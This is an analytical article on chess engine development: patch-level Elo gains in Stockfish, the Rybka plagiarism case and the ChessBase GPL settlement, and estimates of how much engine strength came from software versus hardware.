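Stockfish took more than three years to get from its first network to the eighth version of the design, in Stockfish 16.1, but about ten months to go from SFNNv10 to SFNNv16. The engine also gained strength faster in 2026 than in the preceding years, and the new inputs are probably part of the reason. But each release also changes the search, so the gains claimed for Stockfish 18 and 19 don't show how much the networks contributed.

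### What individual patches gained

Fishtest's results for individual patches are clearer. Except for the hybrid, the Elo figures in the table follow from the wins and losses in each test. The 2025 and 2026 figures have margins of error of roughly 0.6 to 2 Elo.

| Date | Change | Short games | Long games |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | First network replaces hand-written evaluation | 93 | – |
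| August 2020 | Hand-written evaluation returns for lopsided positions | about 20 | – |
| November 2025 | Faster code for threat inputs | 4.3 | – |
| February 2026 | Threats against kings removed | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| June 2026 | Piece and threat sums merged | 4.6 | – |
| August 2026 | Network that runs more slowly | −0.6 | 0.4 |

The switch to a neural network gained about 20 times as much as the best of the patches from 2025 and 2026. Several of those patches gained strength by making the engine faster. Viren6 (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20251113-2113*, came a day after the threat inputs and only made them faster to compute. In June 2026, anematode (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260610-0640*, merged the sums for pieces and for threats, which Stockfish had stored separately and added together before each evaluation. This halved the space the accumulator takes up in the processor's cache. Each patch gained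 about as much as a 2 per cent speed-up would, by the developers' earlier estimate that 1 per cent of speed is worth about 2.1 Elo in short games.

By contrast, the August 2026 patch, described in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026), reduced the share of zeros in the first layer's clipped output from more than 60 per cent to between 50 and 52 per cent. The engine could skip fewer numbers and became significantly slower. The developers didn't know what had caused this.

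The patch failed its fast-game test after 376,800 games. The developers then repeated the test with a clock that counted nodes instead of seconds, so that the lower speed no longer mattered, and the new version came out 3.6 Elo ahead. It evaluated positions better, but in fast games its lower speed slightly outweighed that gain. In long games the two versions were about equal, and in very long games the new one passed its test.

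## Open source, copied code and the spread of ideas since 2005

Shogi programmers could add NNUE to Stockfish because anyone may read and change Stockfish's code. Many ideas have spread between engines this way. Programmers have also extracted ideas from rivals' compiled programs, and some have used open code without admitting it.

### Fruit and Rybka

In 2005 Fabien Letouzey, a French programmer, released the source code of his engine Fruit 2.1 under the GNU General Public License (GPL). The GPL lets anyone use, change and sell a program, but people who pass on copies must make the source code available under the same licence. Robert Hyatt had published the code of his engine Crafty earlier, but Fruit was closer in strength to the best engines. It finished second in the 2005 world computer chess championship, with 8.5 points from 11 games.

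Accounts differ on when Letouzey published Fruit's code. Van den Herik, Plaat and colleagues write in *Plagiarism in Game Programming Competitions* that he did so after the championship. An investigation report they quote puts it about six months before Rybka's first public version, released in December 2005. The earlier date is more likely, because Fruit played the championship as version 2.2, which was no longer open source.

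Other programmers soon used Fruit's ideas and code. Late move reductions became popular after Fruit and another open-source engine, Glaurung, adopted them. Toga began as a modified Fruit, and GNU Chess later switched to Fruit's code. Vasik Rajlich, the author of Rybka, said he had gone through Fruit's code "forwards and backwards and took many things". He also guessed in 2005 that Rybka would have been only 20 Elo weaker if Fruit had never appeared.

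That guess looks low. In January 2004, an early Rybka finished 53rd out of 54 in an online tournament. In December 2005, Rybka 1.0 beta won a tournament in Paderborn against several of the best engines, and Rybka then led the rating lists for about five years. The investigators estimated that it gained 855 Elo in little over a year, from 2064 to 2919, and noted that programs past their first year had historically gained at most 50 to 100 a year. The lower rating came from an amateur tournament, so the two figures may not be comparable, but the improvement was clearly very large.

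On the SSDF rating list of November 2006, Fruit 2.2.1 was rated 2842, about 60 points below Rybka 1.2. A programmer who had reproduced Fruit would therefore already have had most of Rybka's strength. This doesn't prove that Rajlich copied Fruit. His own work must also have been valuable, because other programmers could read the same code and none of them got as far.

### Strelka, Ippolit and Houdini

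Rajlich kept Rybka's source code secret, so other programmers tried to reconstruct it from the compiled program. Compiling turns source code into machine instructions and normally discards the names and comments that make it readable. In May 2007 an engine called Strelka appeared and gave the same analysis as Rybka 1.0 beta in many positions. Its author said he had based it on Fruit, but after he published the source code of Strelka 2.0, Rajlich called that version an obvious clone of Rybka 1.0 beta.

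Letouzey also examined Strelka. In an open letter of January 2011, he described it as Fruit rewritten for bitboards, with some new ideas added. Strelka's author had typed all the code himself, but had borrowed much more than the usual few ideas.

If Rajlich and Letouzey were both right, Rybka 1.0 would seem to be largely a rewritten Fruit too. But Strelka may resemble Fruit in ways that Rybka did not. Letouzey noticed that many function and constant names in Strelka were identical to Fruit's. Those names could hardly have come from Rybka's compiled program, so Strelka's author must have worked with Fruit's source code as well.

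In May 2009 a group of anonymous programmers published Ippolit, a strong engine with full source code. Rajlich said they had decompiled Rybka. Some chess forums refused to carry material about Ippolit because its legal status was doubtful, and few people knew of it until October. Houdini, a closed-source engine by Robert Houdart, followed in 2010, and many programmers suspected that it drew on Ippolit's code. By mid-2011, Houdini was among the engines that had overtaken Rybka, according to *Rybka banned by International Games Federation* in The Week in Chess.

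Stockfish has a more straightforward origin. Tord Romstad published Glaurung under the GPL, and in 2008 Marco Costalba used its code to start Stockfish. Romstad joined him, and the licence required Stockfish to stay open source too.

### The case against Rybka

In March 2011, 14 chess programmers, including Letouzey and Romstad, sent an open letter to the International Computer Games Association (ICGA), which ran the world computer chess championship. They called Rybka an advanced derivative of Fruit and asked for an investigation. The ICGA appointed Mark Lefler, Hyatt and Harvey Williamson to lead a panel of 34 people, most of them engine programmers. Rajlich did not supply his source code, so the panel had to analyse the compiled program. *Rybka Investigation and Summary of Findings for the ICGA* (Lefler, Hyatt and Williamson, 2011) presented the results.

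The most damaging evidence of direct copying came from a private version that predated Rybka 1.0 beta. It shared hundreds of lines with Crafty, including obsolete code that Hyatt had left in by accident. Two programmers working independently are very unlikely to write the same useless code. However, Rajlich never entered this version in any of the championships at issue.

The case that Rybka 1.0 beta derived from Fruit rested mainly on similarities between their evaluation functions. Both engines used the same formulas to give pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens a value for each square. To score king safety, both counted the pieces attacking squares around the king, added an amount for each according to its type, and multiplied the total by a weight that depended on the number of attackers. They also counted mobility the same way and checked for the same pawn and rook features.

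Some of these similarities mean little, because Shannon had already listed doubled and isolated pawns in 1950 and most evaluation functions included them. The identical formulas and the large number of matches are harder to explain. The panel reported that Rybka's evaluation was 7.5 standard deviations from those of other programs but nearly identical to Fruit's. That figure is less precise than it looks because it depends on which features the panel chose to compare.

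The evidence was also weaker for later versions. The panel concentrated on Rybka 1.0 beta and stopped at version 2.3.2a. Rybka 3, for which Larry Kaufman had taken charge of the evaluation function, came out two months before the 2008 championship. In ChessBase's interview *ICGA/Rybka controversy*, the ICGA's president, David Levy, acknowledged that the association had not analysed the newer versions extensively. The programmers had argued in their letter that later versions should count as derivatives until Rajlich proved otherwise. That reverses the usual burden of proof, though Rajlich could have answered by showing his code.

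Sixteen panel members voted that Rajlich was guilty, none voted that he was innocent, and the rest did not vote. The ICGA's executive agreed by five votes to none, and *Rybka Disqualified and Banned from World Computer Chess Championships* (Levy, 2011) announced the penalties on 28 June. The ICGA annulled Rybka's four world titles from 2007 to 2010 and its shared second place in 2006. It also demanded the trophies and prize money back and banned Rajlich from its events for life.

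### Ideas, code and the tournament rule

Rajlich offered the ICGA almost no defence. In an email, he denied that Rybka contained other people's game-playing code, apart from what he called standard exceptions, and said the rule's phrase about "derived" code was vague and did not apply. A post by Whittington in *FIDE Rules on ICGA* reproduces another reply, in which Rajlich dismissed the code shown as Rybka's as "just someone's imagination". He was right that it was a reconstruction, but a reconstruction can accurately show what a program calculates even if the original code was laid out differently.

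Søren Riis, a computer scientist and a moderator of Rybka's forum, defended Rajlich in a 31-page article that called the findings misleading and the punishment disproportionate, as Doggers reports in *Controversy over Rybka's disqualification and ban (UPDATE)*. Supporters also argued that Rajlich had copied ideas, as everyone did, but not code.

Copyright law makes a similar distinction, protecting the text of a program but not the ideas behind it. Any programmer may write an engine that penalises a king attacked by several pieces, but may not copy someone else's code for doing so without permission. An identical formula in newly written code falls somewhere in between. Van den Herik and colleagues include an opinion by Krzysztof Siewicz, a specialist in free software, who concluded that the copying described by the panel broke the GPL and probably infringed copyright. He relied on the panel's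 account, which no court ever examined.

The ICGA didn't need to prove a breach of copyright, because its Rule 2 required every program to be original work and obliged teams to name whoever wrote any code theirs derived from. Siewicz pointed out that this was stricter than the GPL, since the association could exclude a close derivative even if its authors had named everyone and published their code. In a later statement quoted in *Rybka Ban Reaffirmed by ICGA*, the association said Rajlich should have obtained Letouzey's permission and named him on the entry form.

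The ICGA had applied the rule to a Fruit derivative before. At the 2006 championship, it excluded Lion++ 1.5 after four rounds because two experts found no original work in it. The team had credited Letouzey in the program's comments but not on the entry form, because it had misunderstood the rule. The ICGA later let the team return with another program. Rybka shared second place in the 2006 tournament and did not receive similar scrutiny until five years later.

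The procedure was more open to objection than the finding. Hyatt had written one of the programs that Rajlich was accused of copying. Williamson belonged to the team behind Hiarcs, which became the 2008 champion when Rybka lost the title. Anthony Cozzie signed the programmers' letter, and his engine Zappa became the 2007 champion. Van den Herik and colleagues, including Levy, reply that sports authorities shouldn't ignore a report of doping because it comes from a rival. That is a good reason to investigate a rival's complaint, but not to let rivals lead the investigation.

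Rebel13.nl, a site that defends Rajlich, adds that the rules at the time did not allow the ICGA to change the results of a finished tournament. The Dutch computer chess association refused to apply the ban. Its chairman wrote in ChessBase's *Feedback on the ICGA/Rybka disqualification scandal* that the ICGA had made "a terrible mess".

Rajlich and Chris Whittington, another programmer, complained to the ethics commission of FIDE, the international chess federation. The commission ruled in 2014 and delivered its decision the next year. Chess for All Ages' *The Rybka* (2015) quotes the part that the complainants published. The commission found that the lifetime ban had no clear basis in the ICGA's statutes and that Rajlich had not been given sufficient procedural guarantees. It gave the ICGA a warning and invited it to change its statutes. In the published part, the commission did not address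 whether Rybka was a derivative of Fruit, so that part does not clear Rajlich of copying.

### Stockfish and ChessBase

In early 2021, the German chess software company ChessBase released Fat Fritz 2 and advertised it as the new number one engine. The Stockfish and Leela teams replied that it was Stockfish with minimal changes. ChessBase withdrew its claim after public criticism, according to Lichess' *Fat Fritz is not the Only Ripoff*, and recalled DVDs that did not give proper credit.

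ChessBase also sold Houdini 6, a 2017 engine it had long presented as original. Lichess' *Stockfish vs ChessBase, Round 1* reports that someone anonymously posted what they claimed was Houdini's source code, and that it closely resembled Stockfish's. The Stockfish team sent ChessBase a formal demand over each product, six weeks apart.

ChessBase was free to modify Stockfish and charge for the result, but it broke the GPL by leaving out the licence text and the source code. Customers therefore did not know that they could copy, change and share what they had bought. Under section 8 of GPL version 3, anyone who breaks the terms loses the right to distribute the program. A first-time offender regains that right by correcting the fault within 30 days of a warning, but a repeat offender does not regain it automatically. The Stockfish team wrote in *Our lawsuit against ChessBase* that its leading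 developers had permanently ended the company's licence because of repeated violations, but that ChessBase kept distributing their code.

Romstad and Stéphane Nicolet, another leading Stockfish developer, sued in Munich in July 2021. According to *Chessbase, Stockfish Reach Settlement Over License Violation Claim*, the judge at a hearing a year later confirmed that the developers could terminate the licence and asked both sides to seek an agreement. A court order by Landgericht München I (2022) records the settlement of 7 November, in which both sides agreed that Fat Fritz 2 and Houdini 6 had not met the terms of the GPL.

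ChessBase had to stop distributing Stockfish code for a year, after which the developers would restore its licence. It agreed to appoint a compliance officer, list its products that contain free software and credit Stockfish. It must also release any network it offers for use with Stockfish under the GPL or a compatible licence. The developers asked for no damages, and ChessTech's *Chessbase won't have Stockfish for a year* (2022) reports that each side paid its own legal costs. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Stockfish* (2022) announced that the agreement also named an independent organisation to check the company's future source code releases.

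The case gave developers of open engines a way to enforce their licence without relying on a tournament ban. It settled less about the use of ideas, because the dispute was over copied code. A company may still read Stockfish's code, learn how its search works and write its own closed engine.

### What engines share now

Engine developers now share training data, tools and testing systems as well as source code. Stockfish's developers trained the network in Stockfish 19 on positions evaluated by Leela, and they publish their own training tools and recipes. Much of this exchange happens through people who work on several projects, such as Gary Linscott, who built Fishtest, helped develop Leela and co-wrote Stockfish's network trainer. Programmers of many other engines test their changes with OpenBench, a free system modelled on Fishtest. Reckless, which was level with Stockfish on one of CCRL's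 2026 lists, also has public source code.

The ICGA relaxed its originality rule for the 2013 championship. Entrants could now include other people's code or data if they had the legal right to use it and named the source. The tournament director could exclude undeclared derivatives that were close enough to make the competition unfair. Competitors could see the list of entries in advance and object, and they had to keep their source code for at least a year.

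As worded, that rule would require a team that trained its network on Leela's data to declare it, but it doesn't define how much borrowing is too much. Levy had declined to set a limit in lines of code, but said that copying a whole procedure for evaluating pawns would be excessive. Such a test is hard to apply to neural networks, because two teams can write all their own code, train on the same positions and end up with engines that evaluate chess in much the same way.

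Matching moves don't prove that code was copied either, because, as van den Herik and colleagues note, two programs may choose the same move when there is no good alternative. They recommend checking the source code with the kind of software that universities use to detect copied assignments, followed by human inspection. That would detect copied code, but not knowledge learned from the same training data.

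### Whether openness raised the pace

Leaders stayed at the top of SSDF's list longer after 2005 than before, although they should have lost their lead sooner if published code helps rivals catch up. From 1997 to 2003, the year-end leader changed every year, among the commercial engines Hiarcs, Fritz, Chess Tiger and Shredder. Shredder stayed first until 2005, and Rybka then led at the end of seven consecutive years. SSDF's list was slow to show that Rybka had lost the lead, but even the five years for which Rybka led other lists were longer than any lead in the preceding period.

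Rybka's long lead suggests a narrower effect, with published code helping the followers more than the leader. Rajlich could read Fruit's code but kept his own closed, and nobody caught up with Rybka until after Ippolit appeared. However, Rajlich took nearly two years to follow Rybka 3 with Rybka 4, so Houdini might have overtaken Rybka even without Ippolit.

The length of Stockfish's lead is a poor measure because, although anyone may copy the engine, a copy would stay ahead only if its developers found improvements faster than everyone who contributes to the original. The speed at which the top rating rose is a better test. The next table uses only SSDF ratings from periods when the leading engines ran on the same processor, which removes most of the effect of hardware.

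| Period | Leading engines | Rise in Elo per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | Chess Tiger, Fritz, Shredder | 25 |
| 2005–2007 | Shredder, then Rybka | 64 |
| 2008–2012 | Rybka | −4 |
| 2012–2016 | Rybka, then Komodo and Stockfish | 36 |
| 2017–2020 | Komodo, then Stockfish | 56 |

The pace of improvement more than doubled just after Fruit's release, but one engine accounts for that rise. The standstill from 2008 to 2012 is misleading because other engines were improving while Rybka remained first on SSDF's list. The recovery after 2012 coincides with the start of Fishtest in 2013, so it can't be credited to open code alone.

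Stockfish's code had been open since 2008, but the engine became slightly weaker in the months just before Fishtest began large-scale testing, and improved quickly afterwards. Open code alone was not enough for rapid progress. But it probably helped Fishtest grow, because volunteers could submit their own patches and lent their computers to an engine that everyone could use for free.

Komodo and Houdini were closed source, but they reportedly improved almost as fast as Stockfish between 2013 and 2017. Their programmers could read Stockfish's code while keeping their own secret, and ChessBase later conceded that Houdini 6 used Stockfish. Part of the closed engines' progress therefore came from open source, so their similar pace is only weak evidence that openness made no difference.

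Over the whole period, including hardware changes, the top rating on the SSDF list rose no faster after Fruit than before. Openness may have kept the pace up as improvements became harder to find, but the ratings can't show what would have happened without it.

NNUE is the clearest case of open code saving time. Nasu had published the design, so programmers of closed engines could have tried it from 2018 on. But Noda, a shogi programmer, was the first to make it work in chess, and could add it to Stockfish without asking anyone. Stockfish's developers could then adopt the result the following year.

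## How much of the rise came from software and how much from hardware

Comparing engines on the same processor shows how much their software has improved, but not how much engines gained from faster processors. Measuring that gain requires testing old engines with more computing power and new engines with less. The few tests of this kind suggest that hardware contributed more between 1995 and 2010, and software more between 2013 and 2021. The result also depends on how strong the compared engines are.

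### The four-way test

A complete test runs an old and a new engine on both an old and a new computer.

| | 1997 computer | 2021 computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 engine | 2400 | 2900 |
| 2021 engine | 2800 | 3500 |

The total rise is 1,100 Elo. The new software alone adds 400 and the new hardware alone adds 500. The other 200 appear only when both are new, so whether they count as software or hardware depends on which upgrade comes first. The same is true of the switch to Lazy SMP.

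In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, attributed the progress to better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. In his example, these contribute 400, 500 and 200 Elo respectively. He wanted to estimate how quickly software would improve if people put far more research into it, which requires separating out the adaptation. He offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment.

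Christiano proposed measuring progress in computing power instead of Elo, using two matches. In the first, the old engine runs on a computer of its own time, and the tester measures how little computing power the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine runs on a modern computer, and the tester measures how much computing power the old engine needs to keep up. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which the old engine's computing power must grow. If the new engine can win the first match with 1 per cent of the old computer's power, and the old engine needs 10,000 times the new computer's power in the second, software has improved 100-fold at the old level of play and 10,000-fold at the new one.

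### Why the level of play matters

Software gains differ from hardware gains because a better search saves more work the deeper it goes. A contributor to the forum thread *Hardware vs Software* put the effective branching factor of engines at 4 in the early 1990s and 2 in 2008. At ten plies, the lower branching factor cuts the search about 1,000-fold, from about a million positions to a thousand. At 20 plies, it cuts the search about a million-fold. Uri Blass objected in the same thread that engines which prune more play worse at equal depth, so the true savings are smaller. They still grow with depth, however.

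Whether software or hardware contributed more depends on the level of play used for the comparison. Tests by Michael Hippke indicate that Stockfish 8, from 2016, could have matched Fritz, the 1995 world computer chess champion, with about a fiftieth of the computing power. The cost of a given amount of computing power had meanwhile fallen by far more than a factor of 1,000, so hardware improved much more than software when measured at the 1995 level. But Fritz would have needed more computing power than anyone could supply to play like a 2015 engine, so software was far more important by that standard.

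### How much a doubling is worth

Many estimates avoid such matches by assuming a fixed Elo gain for every doubling of an engine's time or speed, although the gain shrinks as engines get more computing power. In a 2013 experiment, Houdini 3 played against itself, with one side searching twice as many positions per move as the other.

| Positions per move | Gain in Elo from the doubling |
|---|---|
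| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 237 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 115 |
| 2 million to 4 million | 79 |

On average, the gain from each doubling was about an eighth smaller than the gain from the one before. Self-play probably exaggerates all of these gains, but not the downward trend. A deeper search helps only when it changes the engine's move for the better, and an engine that already searches deeply has fewer bad moves left to correct.

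Stockfish's results follow the same pattern. The matches between one and eight threads described earlier, also reported in *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023), imply that doubling the time was worth about 131 Elo in short games, compared with 73 in longer ones. Larry Kaufman, quoted in *Calculate Elo increased based on having 8, 16 or 32 cores* (Picado, 2021), expected extra threads to add even less after NNUE arrived because a single thread was already so strong. In results posted in March 2026, Stockfish 18 gained only 10 Elo from using four cores instead of two, and about nine in ten games were drawn.

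The fixed Elo gain assumed for each doubling of computer speed can determine how much of the rise is credited to software. If engines gained 1,000 Elo while computers doubled in speed ten times, then at 80 Elo per doubling, hardware accounts for 800 points and software for 200. At 50 Elo per doubling, each accounts for 500.

Grace used this kind of calculation in her 2013 report. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) explains that she took the value of a hardware doubling from earlier publications and attributed the rest of the rise to software. Across her six fields, gains from software were 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware. AI Impacts describes the chess estimates as very noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress. These estimates can't settle the question because they depend so heavily on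 the uncertain value of a hardware doubling.

### Modern engines on slow computers

The evidence is stronger for Christiano's first match, because slowing an engine down is easy. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) looked for the slowest computer on which Stockfish 8 could still play at Kasparov's level. He ran 10,000 matches between the engine, slowed-down versions of itself and a series of older engines, limiting how many positions each could search. He then used old benchmarks to convert those limits into processor speeds. Stockfish 8's rating fell from about 3400 to 2850, Kasparov's level, at 68 million instructions per second. A 100 MHz Intel 486, a PC processor introduced in 1994, could execute 70 million per second.

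A PC sold three years before Deep Blue's victory was fast enough to match the world champion, but nobody yet knew how to program it to do so. Hippke calls this a hardware overhang, meaning that computers are powerful enough for a task but the software isn't good enough. He estimated that the overhang in chess peaked at slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. It was smaller on the PCs of the 1980s, which were too slow for even a good search to look far ahead.

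The exact year is uncertain, partly because Hippke worked down from a rating of 3400 that comes from games between engines and is only weakly connected to human ratings. But matches between versions of the same engine exaggerate differences in strength, so the slowed-down Stockfish may have been stronger than he calculated. In January 2020, a forum contributor estimated that Stockfish running at 5,000 positions per second would rate at least 2700 on the human scale. Hippke had also left the memory unchanged, and he later estimated that this and related advantages were worth about a factor of two in speed, or 18 months of hardware progress. Corrections of that size would not eliminate the overhang.

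He repeated the experiment the next year in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, with published sources so that others could check it. The results differed in detail, but Stockfish 8 still had a rating of about 3000 when slowed to the speed of a 1997 PC.

Leela did less well than Stockfish on slow processors. Hippke found that Leela reached a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, while Stockfish 8 needed about half as much computing power to reach the same rating. He concluded that neural networks reduce the overhang, because an old computer may be unable to run them.

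In 2014, Komodo 8 ran on a smartphone and played Deep Shredder 10, an engine from 2006, on a quad-core Intel i7. The phone took about 50 times as long as the i7 to search the starting position to 20 plies. Komodo won four games and drew two, and the tester, who had to enter the moves by hand, stopped there. Six games are too few to measure Komodo's lead, but the result makes it unlikely that eight years of software progress was worth much less than a 50-fold increase in hardware speed.

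SSDF's testers had found something similar in 2008. According to results Blass posted in *Hardware vs Software*, Rybka 3 on the old single-core Athlon scored 40 points to 39 against Deep Shredder 11 and Zappa Mexico II on the new four-core machine. Both opponents were strong engines, and their processor's four cores together ran eight times as many clock cycles per second as the Athlon.

### Old engines with more computing power

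For Christiano's second match, Hippke first ran Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, on a modern computer against Stockfish. He reports in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* that Stockfish won all 1,000 games. The gap was clearly huge, but he couldn't measure it without some draws or losses. He estimated that collecting ten draws would take 15 days of computing, or a day on a 16-core machine, so he switched to two engines closer in strength.

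One comparison used Stockfish 3 from 2013, Stockfish 13 from 2021, and a good desktop processor from each of those years. Stockfish searched 10 million positions per second on the older processor and 78 million on the newer one, about eight times as many. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing time (range 30 to 35) to play level with Stockfish 13, a compute-equivalent gain of 32. With eight times as much computing time, about what the newer processor provided, Stockfish 3 closed 189 Elo of the gap.

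Hippke divided this 189 Elo by the gap between the two versions, using both CCRL's figure of 379 Elo and the Stockfish team's 631. He concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50 per cent of the progress and software the rest. But CCRL and the Stockfish team had both tested the two versions on equal hardware, so their figures measure only the software improvement. Upgrading the computer as well would have added another 189 Elo, so hardware's share should be calculated from the sum of the hardware and software gains.

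| Gap on equal hardware | Hippke's share for hardware | Combined rise | Hardware's share of the combined rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 379 (CCRL) | 50% | 568 | 33% |
| 631 (self-play) | 30% | 820 | 23% |

The CCRL gap is the better measure of general strength, so hardware's share was about a third. Even that is probably somewhat high, because it assumes that the faster computer would have helped Stockfish 13 as much as Stockfish 3, and each doubling of speed adds less to a stronger engine's rating.

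The Elo figures also don't fit together well. If the first three doublings gained 189 Elo, or 63 each, the last two would have to gain 95 each to close a gap of 379, even though the gain should shrink with each doubling. Hippke recommends at least 100 games for a useful result, but the margin of error for 100 games is still several dozen Elo, which could explain the discrepancy.

Counting doublings avoids the Elo scale. Software's factor of 32 is five doublings and hardware's factor of eight is three, so hardware supplied three of the eight, or 38 per cent. The real share is a little lower because the newer processor had 16 cores instead of four, and a parallel search wastes some of the extra speed. At the efficiency Stockfish's developers measured, the new processor provided about 2.7 doublings, which reduces hardware's share to 35 per cent. By both methods, software accounts for roughly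 two-thirds of the progress between 2013 and 2021.

Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less, though he expected the same result in longer ones. He also left out opening books and endgame tablebases. He guessed that seven-piece tablebases were worth about 50 Elo, but *Useful data*, a page in Stockfish's documentation, lists a gain of about 11 Elo for six-piece ones. Neither figure would change the split between software and hardware much.

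The same pair of engines provides a check on a popular shortcut. To convert Elo to computing power, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use the formula

compute-equivalent gain = e^(ΔE / 142.987)

where ΔE is the rating difference. A lead of 99 Elo then counts as one doubling. The constant agrees with the Stockfish developers' estimate that 1 per cent of speed adds 1.43 Elo in long games, but they recommended such estimates only for speed-ups below about 5 per cent. For the gap of 631 Elo between Stockfish 3 and 13, the formula gives a factor of 82, and for the CCRL gap it gives 14. Hippke's matches gave 32. The formula is convenient for following a long series of versions, but it can be wrong by more than a factor of two over eight years.

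### Crafty from 1995 to 2010

Robert Hyatt could test a much longer period because he had kept the source code of his engine Crafty. In a 2010 forum post, *Final results*, he compared the 1995 version, 10.18, with version 23.4. Each version played two runs of 30,000 games against the same opponents on the same hardware, and the newer one rated 360 Elo higher.

Hyatt measured the effect of hardware by giving the old version half its normal time, which lowered its rating by 76 Elo, and then a quarter, which lowered it by another 88. He rounded this to 80 Elo per doubling of speed. The old version had searched 20,000 positions per second on a 90 MHz Pentium in 1995. On a six-core Intel i7 it reached 30 million, which he reduced to 22.5 million to allow for the inefficiency of parallel search. That is a little over 1,000 times the original speed, or ten doublings, worth 800 Elo. Hyatt concluded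 that hardware had contributed about two-thirds of Crafty's progress and software a third.

He didn't much trust either number, but was reasonably certain that the ratio would hold. It may well have held for Crafty, but others wanted to know about chess engines in general, and Crafty had fallen behind. Two versions of Crafty had finished third and fourth in the 1996 world microcomputer championship, but by 2010 it was about 200 to 300 Elo weaker than Rybka. Adding that difference to the software side raises its share to between 41 and 45 per cent.

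Another programmer in the discussion used interim results from the same tests to argue that software had contributed more than hardware. He added 300 Elo for Rybka to Crafty's 377, then divided the total by 60 Elo per doubling instead of 80. That gave 11.3 doublings, equivalent to a computer 2,500 times as fast, while Hyatt's highest estimate of the actual hardware speedup was 1,500 times. The two men disagreed mainly over how much Elo a doubling was worth. Hyatt had at least measured this for his own engine, though only for two of the ten doublings. He suspected that each further halving of the engine's speed would lower its rating by even more, in which case hardware contributed more than 800 Elo.

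They also disagreed about how much faster computers had become. One core of the new processor ran Crafty about 250 times as fast as the 1995 Pentium did, but the other programmer estimated that it ran the old Rebel program only about 100 times as fast. Crafty used bitboards, which benefit from 64-bit processors, and Hyatt had recompiled it for the new machine. The Rebel test used the version its author had compiled in the 1990s. The speedup from new hardware therefore depends on the software that runs on it.

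### What 88 per cent of the variance means

In one statistical study, hardware seems to account for nearly all of the rise. Thompson and colleagues collected the ratings and computing power of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019. They found that a tenfold increase in computing power went with a rise of 242 Elo, or 73 Elo per doubling, and that differences in computing power explained 88 per cent of the variation in ratings. They attributed the other 12 per cent to things like better algorithms.

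The 88 per cent shows how closely ratings tracked computing power, not how much of the progress hardware caused. Computing power in the data grew by an average of 38 per cent a year, or tenfold about every seven years. Suppose that each tenfold increase added 120 Elo, and that better software added another 120 over the same seven years. A regression on computing power alone would then estimate a gain of 240 Elo per tenfold increase and explain almost all of the variation in ratings, even though hardware had caused only half of the rise. The regression can't separate the two causes because they grew together, and its result would be similar if software had caused three-quarters of the rise.

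Thompson and colleagues defend their causal language by pointing to engineering experiments in which more computing power improves performance. Those experiments establish that hardware has an effect, but not that the effect is as large as the regression suggests. They acknowledge that chess after 1997 may be an exception to their argument, when programs began to run on cheaper computers and developers may have paid less attention to proving that extra computing power was worth its cost.

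The effects of computing power and software are easiest to separate in the years since 1997. On Hippke's 2021 desktop processor, Stockfish could search 78 million positions per second, well under half of Deep Blue's 200 million. Stockfish on that processor is still certainly far stronger than Deep Blue. If computing power explained nearly everything, it would be slightly weaker.

### Tests with newer engines

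Most of these experiments predate neural evaluation or include only its first months. Hobbyists have since run several matches between newer engines with very unequal thinking times. In Kovaci's *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre* (April 2026), Houdini 6.03 had fifteen minutes per game plus ten seconds per move, while Stockfish 18 had nine seconds plus a tenth of a second. Each engine ran on one thread of the same processor, and Houdini had 16 times as much memory for its hash table. Stockfish won 41 games, lost 10 and drew 49, a lead of about 110 Elo with a margin of error of about 50.

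The compute-equivalent gain from Houdini 6, a 2017 engine, to Stockfish 18 was therefore more than 100, at least at this level of play. Houdini 6 used Stockfish code, which may have exaggerated Stockfish 18's lead but should have less effect on the time ratio needed to make the engines even. In a later tournament at the same odds, Kovaci matched Houdini against 20 newer engines, most weaker than Stockfish. Houdini scored 49.5 per cent over 800 games, so the gain to the average modern engine was about 100.

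In *The future of computer chess*, a forum thread from October 2025, Zhukov posted the result of a match between two engines from before the switch to neural networks. Fruit 2.1, from 2005, played a 2020 version of Stockfish that still used the hand-written evaluation. Fruit had 1,000 times as much time on the same hardware and lost heavily.

Stockfish's developers made a similar claim when they released Stockfish 17, telling users of version 14 that they could now analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality. *Stockfish 1 with 12 threads and 2 hours vs Stockfish 17.1*, by Omnius8472, describes a game in which Stockfish 17.1 had one minute and beat version 1.9.1, which had two hours, though one game proves very little.

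The next table puts the more useful comparisons together. The figure for Crafty converts its 360 Elo at 80 per doubling.

| Old and new engine | Approximate years between them | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Crafty 10.18 and 23.4 | 15 | about 22 |
| Fruit 2.1 and Stockfish in 2020 | 15 | over 1,000 |
| Stockfish 3 and 13 | 8 | 32 |
| Houdini 6 and Stockfish 18 | 8 | over 100 |
| Stockfish 14 and 17 | 3 | at least 6 |

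A factor of 32 in eight years means that software efficiency doubled every 1.6 years. From Stockfish 14 to 17 it doubled at least about every 1.2 years, if the developers' claim of a sixfold gain is accurate. Yet Stockfish's rating rose more slowly after 2021 than before. The stated gains from version 14 to 17 add up to 132 Elo, or only about 51 per doubling. This suggests that ratings rose more slowly because each doubling added less Elo, rather than because software progress slowed. The evidence is thin, because the developers didn't explain how they arrived at the factor of six, and the qualifiers "at least" and "up to" make both that factor and the Elo total imprecise.

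### Computing power used in development

These comparisons count only the computing power an engine uses while playing. Modern engines also benefit from the large amount of computing power developers used beforehand to test patches and produce training data. Whether the resulting strength counts as a software or hardware gain depends on the question being asked.

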